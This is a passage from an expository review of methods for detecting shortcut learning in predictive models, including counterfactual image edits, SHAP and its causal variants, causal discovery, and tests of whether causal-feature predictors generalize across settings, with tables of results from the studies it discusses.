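Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, applied this kind of audit to medical images. Their editor, FastDiME, uses a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in many small steps. To remove a pacemaker, FastDiME does the following:

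1. It adds noise to the scan until the details blur.
2. It removes the noise step by step. At each step, a separate classifier that recognizes pacemakers steers the image towards "no pacemaker", while a penalty keeps it close to the original.
3. Halfway through, it starts comparing the emerging image with the original and restores every region that has hardly changed.

The last step keeps the edit local. FastDiME is also faster than its predecessor, DiME, which generated a complete image at every step to work out how to guide the edit. FastDiME edited 1,000 photographs in 46 minutes, while DiME took 12 hours.

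To test the audit, Weng and colleagues varied how useful the suspected shortcut was for prediction in the training data. For each task, they built three training sets, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases had the shortcut, and trained a classifier on each. They then reversed the shortcut in a balanced set of test images and recorded the change in the predicted probability.

| Prediction and suspected shortcut | Positive training cases with the shortcut | AUC, same mix as training | AUC, balanced test | Change on removing it | Change on adding it |
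|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
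| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Age from a face, smile | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | −0.36 | +0.27 |
| | 75% | 0.91 | 0.84 | −0.18 | +0.04 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.09 | −0.04 |

In all four tasks, the predictions changed most for the classifier trained on the most biased data. The fall in AUC between the two test sets followed a similar pattern, but measuring it requires a diagnosis for every test image and, like a poor score at a new hospital, it does not identify the feature the classifier relies on.

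The true effect of drawing a device on a scan is zero, so these changes are also gaps. The choice of intervention matters because doctors insert a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung. A trial of real drains would presumably show that they make a collapsed lung less likely, and an auditor who used that result as the true effect would be comparing the effect of a real drain with the effect of a picture of one.

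The last row of the table shows an error by the editor. Removing a smile lowered the prediction by 0.09, and adding one lowered it by 0.04. Smiling cannot have both effects if it moves every prediction in the same direction. Suppose that adding a smile changes the prediction by e, removing one changes it by −e, and either edit also changes it by b. Then −e + b = −0.09 and e + b = −0.04, so e is 0.025 and b is −0.065. On these assumptions, most of the change came from the editing itself, not the smile. An auditor who only removed smiles would have reported an effect of 0.09, more than three times the 0.025 estimated here.

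The drain results suggest the opposite problem, that the edits were incomplete. Weng and colleagues checked their edits by measuring how much the pixels changed, how closely the edited images resembled real ones statistically, and how much the edits changed the confidence of the classifier that steers the editing. FastDiME beat DiME on the first two measures for all three medical datasets. On the third, removing pacemakers changed the steering classifier's confidence by 0.76 on average, but removing drains changed it by only 0.22. Many drains may therefore have remained partly visible, which would explain why the diagnostic classifier's output fell by just 0.04 when the editor tried to remove drains but rose by 0.22 when it added them.

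Weng and colleagues also report the average size of the change, regardless of direction. With balanced training data, adding or removing the pacemaker still moved individual predictions by 0.12 on average, although the rises and falls nearly cancelled. An auditor usually has one model, not a graded series of three, and could not tell from this figure alone whether the model uses a shortcut or is reacting normally to the editing itself. Control edits like the random patches in the COVID-19 study would provide a baseline.

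To keep the editor from learning the link between device and disease, the researchers trained the medical steering classifiers only on patients with the disease. Among those patients, a classifier cannot use the presence of the disease to recognize a pacemaker, although it might still use the disease's severity. Restoring unchanged regions also helps, but mainly when the feature and the disease occupy different parts of the image. It helps less with a chest drain, which lies next to the collapsed lung it treats.

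### Edits that radiologists checked

Automatic quality measures cannot determine whether an edited scan shows a disease that nobody asked for. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used human readers to check a tool that adds a disease to a normal chest X-ray in response to a written instruction. A radiologist and a radiology resident examined 800 edited X-rays without knowing the instructions. They considered 93% realistic, though they saw no real scans for comparison. For six of the eight findings tested, they saw the requested finding in 89–99% of cases. Emphysema and lung nodules appeared less reliably, and the researchers dropped them.

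The readers also found an enlarged heart in many scans where the instruction had not mentioned one. They found it in 92% of the scans edited to show edema (fluid in the lungs), which is medically plausible because heart failure often causes both. They also found it in 35–50% of the scans edited to show each of the other findings, including hernia.

Cooke and colleagues then ran four existing diagnostic models on normal scans and their edited versions. They counted a rise in the prediction for any disease other than the one the edit was meant to add as a sign of a shortcut. All four models showed such rises. In Ark+, the model with the least evidence of shortcuts, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points relative to other patients.

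Some of those rises may be correct. Suppose an edit that adds a lung mass also makes the heart look enlarged to radiologists in 40% of scans. A perfect detector of enlarged hearts would raise its average probability by 0.40. If a model raised it by 0.55, the excess would be 0.15, but an auditor who assumed that the edit had added only a mass would report the full 0.55. The radiologists' readings make this subtraction possible because they measure the edit's effect on the outcome. Cooke and colleagues use these readings as a reference for predicted probabilities, but they report their main results in percentiles, and a rate of disease can't be subtracted from a percentile.

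The researchers also trained a model on a mixture of real and edited scans, using the readers' rates as labels for diseases the edits had unintentionally added. Its AUC was 3–19% higher than that of a model trained only on real scans from the same source in internal tests, and 1–11% higher for five of the six findings in external tests. Because each edit was meant to add a single disease, the model also developed a tendency to underestimate the chance of a second disease when one was already present.

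### Matched edits to proteins

Comparing an edit with a control edit is also useful outside imaging. *ISAAC* (Tarantino, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined networks that predict whether a drug will bind to a protein. The networks receive the protein as a sequence of amino acids. Drugs bind in a pocket formed by some of these amino acids, so a network that has learned how binding works should respond more to changes inside the pocket than to changes elsewhere.

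ISAAC changes a set of amino acids in the pocket, then changes an equal number at random positions outside it, and leaves the drug alone. The change is either a mask that hides the amino acid or a substitution by a chemically similar one. After many edits of both kinds, it calculates

score = |m_pocket| / (|m_pocket| + |m_random|),

where each m is the median change in the predictor's output. A score of 0.5 means that both kinds of edit matter equally. The locations of the pockets come from a database of known protein structures. Of the 379 proteins in the test data, 208 had pockets that the researchers could match fully to the sequence.

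| Predictor | AUC | Score | Score with masks | Score with substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvDTI | 0.876 | 0.414 | 0.402 | 0.427 |
| DeepDTA | 0.907 | 0.441 | 0.427 | 0.448 |
| TAPB | 0.882 | 0.521 | 0.440 | 0.586 |

The most accurate predictor did not have the highest score, and two of the three responded more to random edits than to edits in the pocket. Tarantino and colleagues attribute TAPB's better result to its design, which directs attention to parts of the protein. However, TAPB scores above 0.5 only with substitutions. With masks, all three predictors score below 0.5.

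The random control edits are also scattered along the sequence, while the selected pocket positions are mostly next to each other. This matters because DeepConvDTI and DeepDTA are convolutional networks, which read a sequence through short overlapping windows. With windows of eight amino acids, 20 adjacent changes affect 27 windows, but 20 scattered changes can affect 160. The two networks might therefore respond more to the random edits even if they relied on the pocket. Tarantino and colleagues acknowledge the difference and recommend control edits arranged in the same way as the pocket edits.

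ISAAC relies on expert knowledge that edits to the binding pocket should matter more than other edits, which is weaker than knowing the true effect of each edit. This is enough to rank predictors, but not to calculate the gap between a predictor's response and the true effect. Replacing an amino acid in the pocket with a similar one may not affect binding, in which case a good predictor's output should not change.

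### Retraining the model to use an attribute more or less

A patient's age can't be edited out of an X-ray because it shows in the bones, heart and lungs. Age also has real effects on the risk of disease, so a prediction that responds to age is not necessarily wrong. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, avoid both problems by intervening on the model's training.

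They define a shortcut differently from the usage here, as an effect of the attribute that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Their test, ShorT, has three steps:

1. Train many versions of the model with a second task, predicting the patient's age from the same internal features as the disease. Rewarding success at this task makes the features carry more information about age, and penalizing success makes them carry less.
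2. For each version, measure how much age information the features contain (by how accurately a simple predictor can recover age from them) and how unfair the model is.
3. Check whether unfairness rises and falls with the amount of age information.

Unfairness here means that the rates of correct and false alarms change with age. A value of 0.01 on the researchers' scale corresponds to a change of about 10.5% per decade of age.

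For each X-ray task, Brown and colleagues trained 125 versions of the model, using five random starts for each of 25 settings of the reward or penalty. The first task was to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in the NIH's X-rays. Patients with effusion were on average only about three years older than the others. To check whether the test responds to the shortcut's strength, they also selectively removed patients to create a biased dataset, with an age difference of 11.2 years, and a balanced one. In the table, a negative correlation means that versions with less age information were fairer, which is the sign of a shortcut.

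| Task and training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne, in photographs of skin | −0.18 | 0.075 |

For effusion, the test gave the expected order, but AUC on held-out data gave the wrong one, averaging 0.901 for the biased data and 0.882 for the original data. Measuring how much age information a model encoded was also not enough to detect shortcut learning. Among versions that encoded age about equally well, those trained on balanced data were almost perfectly fair, while those trained on biased data had a disparity of about 47% per decade of age.

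Brown and colleagues also found that a model that detects enlarged hearts used race as a shortcut. Fairer versions of that model were as accurate as the original, so a developer could choose one of them. With the biased effusion data, however, fairer versions were slightly less accurate.

The acne model detected acne less often in older patients, and its age disparity reached 53% per decade. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, and the model encoded age strongly. Because the correlation between age information and unfairness was not significant, Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning was probably not the cause of the disparity. They suggest other explanations, such as acne looking different in older people or the labels being less accurate for them.

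The statistical evidence for that conclusion is weak. The acne correlation (−0.18) is nearly as large as the effusion correlation in the original data (−0.22), which the researchers count as a shortcut. The p-value depends on how many versions of the model they train and keep, and with 125 versions the acne correlation would also have met the usual 0.05 threshold. A safer conclusion is that both tasks show a weak relationship.

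ShorT can show that the way a model encodes age contributes to its unfairness, and that encoding age less strongly would make it fairer, but not how strongly a prediction ought to depend on age. If being ten years older actually raised the risk of effusion by 2 percentage points, the test could not distinguish a model that adds 2 points from one that adds 6, unless the larger effect also made errors less even across ages. It would also miss a shortcut that harms all age groups equally. The test is enough for a developer choosing between versions of a model, but an outside auditor who can only query the finished model cannot run it, because it requires retraining.

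## Audits that use observed data alone

Sometimes an auditor cannot edit inputs and run the model on them. A vendor may provide only a file of past cases with the model's predictions, or the feature may be impossible to edit, like a patient's age in an X-ray. The auditor then has to infer the feature's effect on the prediction, as well as its effect on the outcome, from recorded cases.

### What SHAP scores measure

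Many audits begin with importance scores, and the best-known tool for producing them is SHAP. It explains one prediction at a time. SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the features of the case one by one, and records how far the expected prediction moves as each feature appears. Because the result depends on the order, it averages over all orders. With n features, the score of feature j is

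φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets of the other features and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. This is the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint cost among players. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

In the worked example, the predictor that uses only the watermark outputs 0.74 for a scan that has it, and its average output is 0.50. The watermark's score is therefore 0.24 when it is present and −0.24 when it is absent. The difference, 0.48, matches the watermark's effect on the prediction. An auditor cannot learn from this difference, or from any other query of the model, that the true effect is 0.

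Scores can also misstate a feature's effect on the prediction. Suppose the predictor also receives the patient's district and ignores the watermark, giving 0.8 for the badly hit district and 0.2 for the other. Some versions of SHAP fill in the hidden features from cases with the same values for the revealed ones. For a patient from the badly hit district whose scan has the watermark, these versions give the watermark a score of 0.12 and the district 0.18. The watermark gets a nonzero score because it is correlated with the district, although changing it would not change the output. Other versions fill in hidden features without regard to the revealed ones, and give the correct scores of 0 for the watermark and 0.30 for the district.

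A score of zero can also mislead. If a predicted risk rises steadily with age, a patient of exactly average age gets an age score of zero, even though making that patient older would raise the prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for flexible models such as neural networks and without further assumptions, scores from SHAP and similar methods cannot guarantee better than random guessing about how a prediction responds to a feature near a given case. An auditor who can query the model many times with the feature changed can answer that question, and should do so instead of relying on scores.

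*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's rankings of features inside a network with the features' measured effects on the network's output, and found that the two differed. SHAP could identify the features that carried added sentiment (AUC 0.79), but when sentiment was removed it did little better than chance (0.52 and 0.51).

For images, the scores are assigned to pixels or patches, not to properties a person would name. Sani and colleagues applied SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, to a network that classifies birds, and both highlighted parts of the bird's body. Wing shape and wing pattern occupy the same pixels, so a highlighted wing does not show which of them affects the prediction, or whether either does.

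Users often read too much into the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims from published papers, including that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score, and that a higher score means a feature is more important for the underlying phenomenon. Neither follows without strong extra assumptions. Raskutti and colleagues recommend stating what a score of zero is supposed to mean, since "irrelevant" could mean that the model ignores the feature, that the feature adds no information about the outcome, or that changing the feature would not change the outcome.

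### Why reporting bugs seems to keep customers

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, warns against interpreting SHAP scores as causal effects. It simulates 10,000 customers of a subscription product and trains XGBoost, a model made of many small decision trees, to predict who will renew. It then compares the model's SHAP scores with the true effects, known from the simulation.

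| Feature | Direction in the SHAP scores | True effect on renewal | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | more renewals | none | customers who need the product report more bugs, and need is not on record |
| Discount | fewer renewals | slightly more | customers with less need get larger discounts |
| Advertising spending | more renewals | none | spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which are on record |
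| Sales calls | more renewals, but too few | more | part of the effect runs through a separate feature, other interactions |
| Regional economy | more renewals | more | none, since the economy is unrelated to the other features |

Encountering a bug makes customers slightly less likely to renew. The number of bugs they report still helps forecast revenue, because it is a proxy for how much they need the product. It would become a shortcut if, for example, the company began to file crash reports automatically, because the count would then be a much weaker proxy for need.

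Dillon and colleagues next try to recover the true effects with double machine learning, a form of adjustment. For advertising, one model predicts spending from the other features, and a second predicts renewal from the same features. The method tests whether the unexplained part of spending is correlated with the unexplained part of renewal. It correctly finds no evidence that advertising affects renewal (p = 0.85). For discounts, it estimates a large negative effect when the true effect is slightly positive, because the data don't include customers' need for the product. An auditor who trusted that estimate would conclude that the audited model was right to respond negatively to discounts.

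Dillon and colleagues consider it safer to adjust for a variable when it is unclear whether to do so. In an audit, adjusting for too much can hide part of a real effect, so a sound predictor may appear to respond too strongly. Adjusting for too little can hide a shortcut by making an association look like an effect. The advice therefore suits an auditor who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a shortcut.

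### Shapley values with causal context

Recording every confounder would not make SHAP scores causal, since, as Flaxman and colleagues found, SHAP also gives high scores to features that the outcome causes. Such features can distort the scores of others as well. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

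G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated. But among patients with a reading of 135, the formula implies that 98% of those with C = 40 have diabetes, compared with 2% of those with C = 90, because a large breakfast accounts for a high reading by itself. Holding a common effect fixed has created an association between its causes, as in the example of the two coins. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make carbohydrates look protective.

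Martin and Haufe's causal context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley, keep the weights in the formula but treat the other features differently. In their version of the ordinary calculation, which uses the outcome instead of a model's output, the contribution of X_j given the features in S is

E[Y | X_j, S] − E[Y | S].

In cc-Shapley it is

E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

Setting the glucose level from outside removes the arrows from breakfast and diabetes to glucose, so glucose no longer links the two. Carbohydrates then score zero, while glucose keeps its positive score. Do-Shapley also intervenes on the feature being scored, so it would give glucose zero too, because raising a patient's glucose does not cause diabetes in this graph. Do-Shapley thus has the same difficulty with glucose that the comparison of effects has with lung opacity.

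For an audit, cc-Shapley has two drawbacks. Its formula contains the outcome but not the predictor, so the scores describe the data rather than what a particular model has learned. For example, a good predictor given both numbers must use breakfast, even though breakfast scores zero. The method also leaves confounding in place, because it observes the feature being scored instead of setting it. In the watermark example, when the district is recorded, the watermark scores 0.12, the same as its ordinary Shapley value.

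cc-Shapley needs no experiments, but it relies on a known causal graph with no hidden confounders. Each feature must also have a fixed meaning, which rules out pixels. The computation grows quickly with the number of features. With 20 features, there are 524,288 possible subsets of the other 19 to consider for each feature, and each subset requires two fitted models.

In a simulated example, ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI look protective against diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed this. Martin and Haufe also used real measurements of eight proteins with a published causal graph. One protein, PKC, has a slight positive association with the target protein. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values were slightly positive. The theory predicts this pattern, but Martin and Haufe compared the values with a plain association, not with the results of an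 experiment that changed PKC.

### Adding the prediction to the causal graph

Sani and colleagues instead apply a causal discovery algorithm to the model's predictions. Their method needs only a file of cases and predictions:

1. Choose features that people can name, such as "curved beak" or "fluid around the lung", and label every image with them.
2. Add the model's prediction for each image as another column.
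3. Run an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference (FCI) on the table, with the rule that the prediction cannot cause any of the features.
4. Read the links between the features and the prediction in the resulting graph.

FCI starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or with some of the other variables held fixed. It then uses the pattern of independences to work out as many arrowheads as it can.

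| Link in the graph | Meaning |
|---|---|
| feature → prediction | the feature is a cause of the prediction |
| feature ↔ prediction | a hidden common cause links them, and the feature is not a cause |
| feature o→ prediction | the feature may be a cause, but a hidden common cause could also explain the link |

Hidden causes can confound named features with a prediction because those features describe the pixels only partially. Nothing can confound the pixels themselves with the prediction, since they are the program's only input. In the earlier example of a disease with two signs on a scan, the list of features may omit the sign that the network uses, and the disease then links the other sign with the prediction. Lighting could have a similar effect in photographs if nobody labeled it.

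Sani and colleagues tested this on simulated images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. They built a classifier whose output depended only on the two kinds of bar, then left horizontal bars off the list of features. Horizontal bars made triangles more likely, so triangles were associated with the prediction. FCI correctly identified that vertical bars might cause the prediction, and that triangles did not cause it but shared a hidden common cause with it.

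FCI could rule out triangles as a cause of the prediction because the list of features included circles. In the simulation, circles also make triangles more likely, but they are independent of the prediction. If triangles affected the prediction, circles would be associated with it too. Without circles on the list, no independence would have distinguished triangles from a real cause, and FCI would have left them as a possible one. The method therefore depends on the list happening to include suitable features.

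The bird classifier was 87% accurate. To audit it, Sani and colleagues condensed 312 labels into 26 features and ran FCI on 50 resampled datasets. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were the most stable possible causes, while wing color was not one. For pneumonia, they trained a network on 240 chest X-rays, half with pneumonia and half with no findings. It was 75% accurate on 55 held-out images. Across 100 resampled datasets, the most stable possible causes among seven findings were infiltration, effusion and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung).

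Sani and colleagues find the X-ray result reassuring because these findings are relevant to pneumonia. However, the healthy images had no findings by design, so all seven findings appeared only on pneumonia images. They would have been associated with the prediction even if the network had detected pneumonia from something else, such as a marker on the scan. Some of the links also did not rule out a hidden common cause, and nobody edited a finding to check whether the prediction changed.

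The method makes no edits, so it relies on the assumptions that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and that there are enough cases to detect it. *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (2026), which also uses FCI to explain models, adds that the way analysts divide continuous measurements into bins can change the graph. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends treating FCI's graphs as hypotheses, not confirmed causal relationships.

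FCI also covers only the features' effects on the prediction, not their effects on the outcome. Its graph shows which features may affect the prediction but not by how much, so it does not measure the gap between the two effects. Sani and colleagues assume an anti-causal task, in which every feature's true effect on the outcome is zero. Someone who knows the subject still has to decide which features are legitimate evidence.

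### Testing which labels mark a shortcut

Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, look for shortcuts in the training data, before there is a model to audit. Their example is diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. Each photograph comes with extra labels, such as the type of camera and the patient's age, sex and medical history. They aim to find which of these labels mark a possible shortcut.

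A label qualifies if it passes two tests:

- It is associated with the disease when all the other labels are held fixed.
- It is associated with the image when the disease and all the other labels are held fixed.

Camera quality can pass both tests if clinics with better cameras see sicker patients. Kidney disease may pass the test for retinopathy because the two often occur together. But if kidney disease does not alter the appearance of the retina, it fails the test for the image, and a predictor cannot use it as a shortcut.

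Independence tests work badly on raw images, which have too many pixels. Zheng and Makar therefore train a model on half the data to predict the extra labels from the image, and use its outputs in place of the image when testing the other half. They tried this on composite photographs of birds. The background (land or water) and small black patches were both associated with the type of bird, and ten other labels affected the type of bird without appearing in the image. The method found exactly the two real shortcuts in all ten runs. With raw images, the tests found exactly those two in one run and only one of them in the other nine.

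These tests can replace an intervention only if the causal graph has a particular form. The disease and the shortcut labels must both affect the image, and they must be associated without either causing the other. The image must not affect any extra label. The data must also include enough combinations of disease and shortcut. In this graph, the true effect of every shortcut label on the disease is zero by assumption.

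If the assumption is wrong, the tests will not reveal it. For example, if ageing raises the risk of retinopathy and also changes how the retina looks, age would pass both tests, and the method would label a real cause as a shortcut. Passing the tests also shows only that a shortcut is available, as with the differences in sharpness between COVID-19 datasets.

Zheng and Makar then train a predictor to avoid the shortcuts they find. On retinal photographs with artificial patches, they reversed the association between patches and disease at test time. Their predictor reached an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for ordinary training. The standard error of the higher figure is 0.026, about as large as the gap, though they describe their result as vastly better. The experiment had only one candidate label, so it did not test the selection step.

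### Phrases that give away a tribunal's decision

Knowing the order of events can replace some of the causal knowledge that these methods require. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) examines models that predict whether a claim at the UK Employment Tribunal will succeed. A useful forecast has to come before the decision, but the available texts summarise published judgments, which judges wrote afterwards. A phrase such as "the claimant failed to" may report the judge's conclusion. It cannot have influenced the decision, and it will not be available when someone needs a forecast.

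Watson and colleagues used 33,158 claims and kept 1,128 for testing. Two law PhD students specializing in employment law read the test summaries, and at least one of them marked 289 as revealing the result. All but one of the standard classifiers did better on these claims than on the others. The exception used only single words, which rarely reveal a decision by themselves.

This difference does not prove that the models used the giveaways, because the outcomes of leaky claims may be easier to predict for other reasons. For example, if a claim was filed years too late, its outcome is easy to predict, and its summary is also likely to mention the dismissal.

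Watson and colleagues therefore examined individual phrases in their best simple model, which predicts outcomes from 5,000 three-word phrases. The language model DeepSeek flagged 200 of these phrases as revealing the result. The researchers then removed the flagged phrases in different ways and measured performance by macro-F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both misses and false alarms and gives equal weight to wins, losses and other outcomes.

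| Version of the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| Trained on all phrases, flagged ones removed from the test texts | 60.85 |
| Flagged phrases removed before training | 61.62 |

The flagged phrases are nearly enough for prediction, and a model that uses only them outscored legal experts who read the same summaries (about 51). But removing the phrases from the test texts lowered the full model's score by only 1.4 points. This is the most direct evidence in the study because it comes from editing the text, and it suggests that the model depended on the phrases only slightly. With 1,128 test claims, some of this small difference may be due to chance.

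Both results depend on whether DeepSeek flagged the right phrases. Two legal experts checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed with each other on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with one expert on 67% and with the other on 53%. The model gave a large weight to one flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", which looks like part of the name of a common claim about unpaid wages. A claimant could write this phrase before any hearing, so the score of 56.07 may partly reflect legitimate information about the type of claim. The retrained model may also still use giveaways that DeepSeek missed, so its score of 61.62 does not establish how well it would forecast undecided cases.

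### Comparing attribution maps

Images have no phrases to list, and a patient's sex may affect an X-ray in ways that people cannot see. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, propose a method called OSCAR for such cases. It compares attribution maps, which score each part of an image by its importance to a model's output, across three models:

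- the model under audit
- a baseline trained for the same task on data in which the suspect attribute is balanced across outcomes
- a model trained to predict the attribute itself

OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by importance for each model, and takes the median rank of each region over all test images. It then removes from the other two rankings what the baseline's ranking can explain, and correlates the remainders. A high correlation means that the audited model gives more weight than the baseline does to the regions that help predict the attribute.

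Achara and colleagues trained models on 10,000 chest X-rays in which nearly all the patients with pleural effusion were women and nearly all the others were men. The correlation was 0.91 for one network design and 0.79 for another, and it fell towards zero as they made the training data more balanced. For photographs of faces, in which blond hair was associated with being female, the correlation started at 0.96 and 0.85 and eventually became negative.

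A simpler check, testing whether sex can be predicted from a model's internal features, did not distinguish models trained on biased data from those trained on balanced data. For one network design on the X-rays, the AUC for predicting sex was 0.92 with the biased data and 0.91 with the balanced data. Brown and colleagues found the same for age.

Correlated maps are still weaker evidence than an edit. Two models can give weight to the same region for different reasons, such as when one uses the shape of a bird's wing and the other uses its pattern. The p-values may also be too small, because the test shuffles regions as if they were independent. Neighboring regions get similar scores because the attribution method in the main experiments enlarges a coarse map. Achara and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational.

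They did run one experiment that changes the model. They reduced the influence of the suspect regions and increased the influence of the regions relevant to the task, then measured accuracy for the combination of sex and label with the lowest accuracy. For one network on the face photographs, this accuracy rose from 21% to 75%, while randomly rearranged maps left it at 21%, which is good evidence that the location of those regions mattered. On the X-rays, it rose from 26% to 30% for one network and fell from 35% to 33% for the other.

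OSCAR assumes that the images are aligned well enough for a region to show the same thing in each, and that the baseline shows how a model would work without the shortcut. It uses the baseline in place of knowledge of the true effect, which is reasonable for hair color in photographs but less so if the attribute affects the risk of disease. Balancing the training data removes the real part of the association along with the spurious part, so a model that correctly learned the real part could appear to be using a shortcut.

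## Whether predictors limited to causal features do better in new settings

Flagging features that do not cause the outcome helps an auditor prevent failures in new settings only if relying on those features makes predictions worse there. One way to test this is to train some predictors only on causes of the outcome and others on all available features, then compare them on data from new settings.

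### Sixteen tasks with real changes of setting

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether predictors limited to causal features do better in new settings, using 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In one task, a predictor is trained to identify which employed adults earn more than $56,000 using data from US regions outside New England, then is tested on data from New England. In another, it is trained to predict diabetes using health survey data from white Americans, then is tested on data from Americans of other races.

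The researchers sorted the features by consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The arguably causal set also includes features that may both affect the outcome and be affected by it, as well as features that plausibly affect the outcome, while the largest set contains all the features.

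| Feature set | Diabetes | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | education, past smoking, sex, marital status | age, sex, race, place of birth |
| Arguably causal adds | 13 more, such as weight, diet and exercise | 11 more, such as education, occupation and hours worked |
| All features adds | 8 more, such as high blood pressure and past strokes | 8 more, such as marital status and type of health insurance |

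Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. These included XGBoost, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for changing settings, five of them based on causal ideas. They tuned and selected the models using only data from the training setting.

In all 16 tasks, predictors using all features had the highest accuracy in both the training setting and the new one, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy in the new setting than predictors limited to causal features. The causal predictors lost less in only one task, hospital mortality, where they made the same prediction for nearly every patient. Their predictions were nearly constant in seven of the 16 tasks, which suggests that the causal sets often contained too little information to be useful.

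Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, repeated the comparison on several of these tasks. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Training setting: causal | Arguably causal | All | New setting: causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
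| IRM | 67.9 | 68.2 | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is best in every training setting. It did worse than the ordinary methods throughout.

For XGBoost, moving from the causal set to the arguably causal set raised accuracy in the new setting by 6.8 points, while adding the remaining features raised it by only 0.3. For three of the five methods that Reddy and colleagues tried, the arguably causal set was 0.5 to 1.2 points more accurate in the new setting than the full set. The features least likely to be causes therefore made little difference to accuracy in the new setting.

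On the income task, an ordinary neural network scored 82.9% in the training regions and 81.5% in New England, while IRM scored 67.9% and 60.2%. On predicting which households receive food stamps, the network fell from 84.7% to 82.0% and IRM from 80.9% to 78.0%. IRM's scores on these two tasks did not vary between random starts, so it may have made the same prediction for everyone.

On diabetes, the network's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.2%. Nastl and Hardt report a gap of 4.7 points between the same two groups for a predictor that gives everyone the same answer, so most of the fall may reflect a higher rate of diabetes in the test group rather than a failure to generalize.

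### Why the other features did so little harm

A feature that doesn't cause the outcome can still have a stable link with it. Suppose that in the worked example the share of patients from the badly hit district rises from 50% to 80%, but the link between watermark and district stays the same. The predictor that uses only the watermark is still right 74% of the time, because it is right for 74% of the patients from each district. A predictor limited to causes of infection would have no input. Using the watermark becomes harmful only when its link with the district changes.

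Reddy and colleagues believe that in much social and medical data, unrecorded causes such as local economic policy vary between settings, and non-causal features improve predictions because they are proxies for those causes. In a simulation, prediction error fell as they added up to 20 proxies for a hidden confounder.

Their evidence from the real tasks is weaker. They show that the features, the outcome and the relationship between them all differ between settings. A hidden confounder could produce those differences, but so could a change in a state's food stamp rules. GPT-4o suggested the specific confounders they list.

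They also present a proof that predictors should learn relationships specific to each setting when a hidden confounder shifts. The proof combines two inequalities that can both hold only if both are equalities. This requires the features to be exactly as informative about the outcome within settings as they are overall, so the proof covers only a special case.

Nastl and Hardt tested the value of non-causal features by removing them one at a time. Accuracy in New England fell significantly when they removed either marital status or the survey year. For sepsis, accuracy fell when they removed the hospital, which was a shortcut in the pneumonia X-rays of Zech and colleagues. But the new setting for sepsis consisted of patients who had spent more than 47 hours in intensive care, not patients in new hospitals, so differences between hospitals could carry over.

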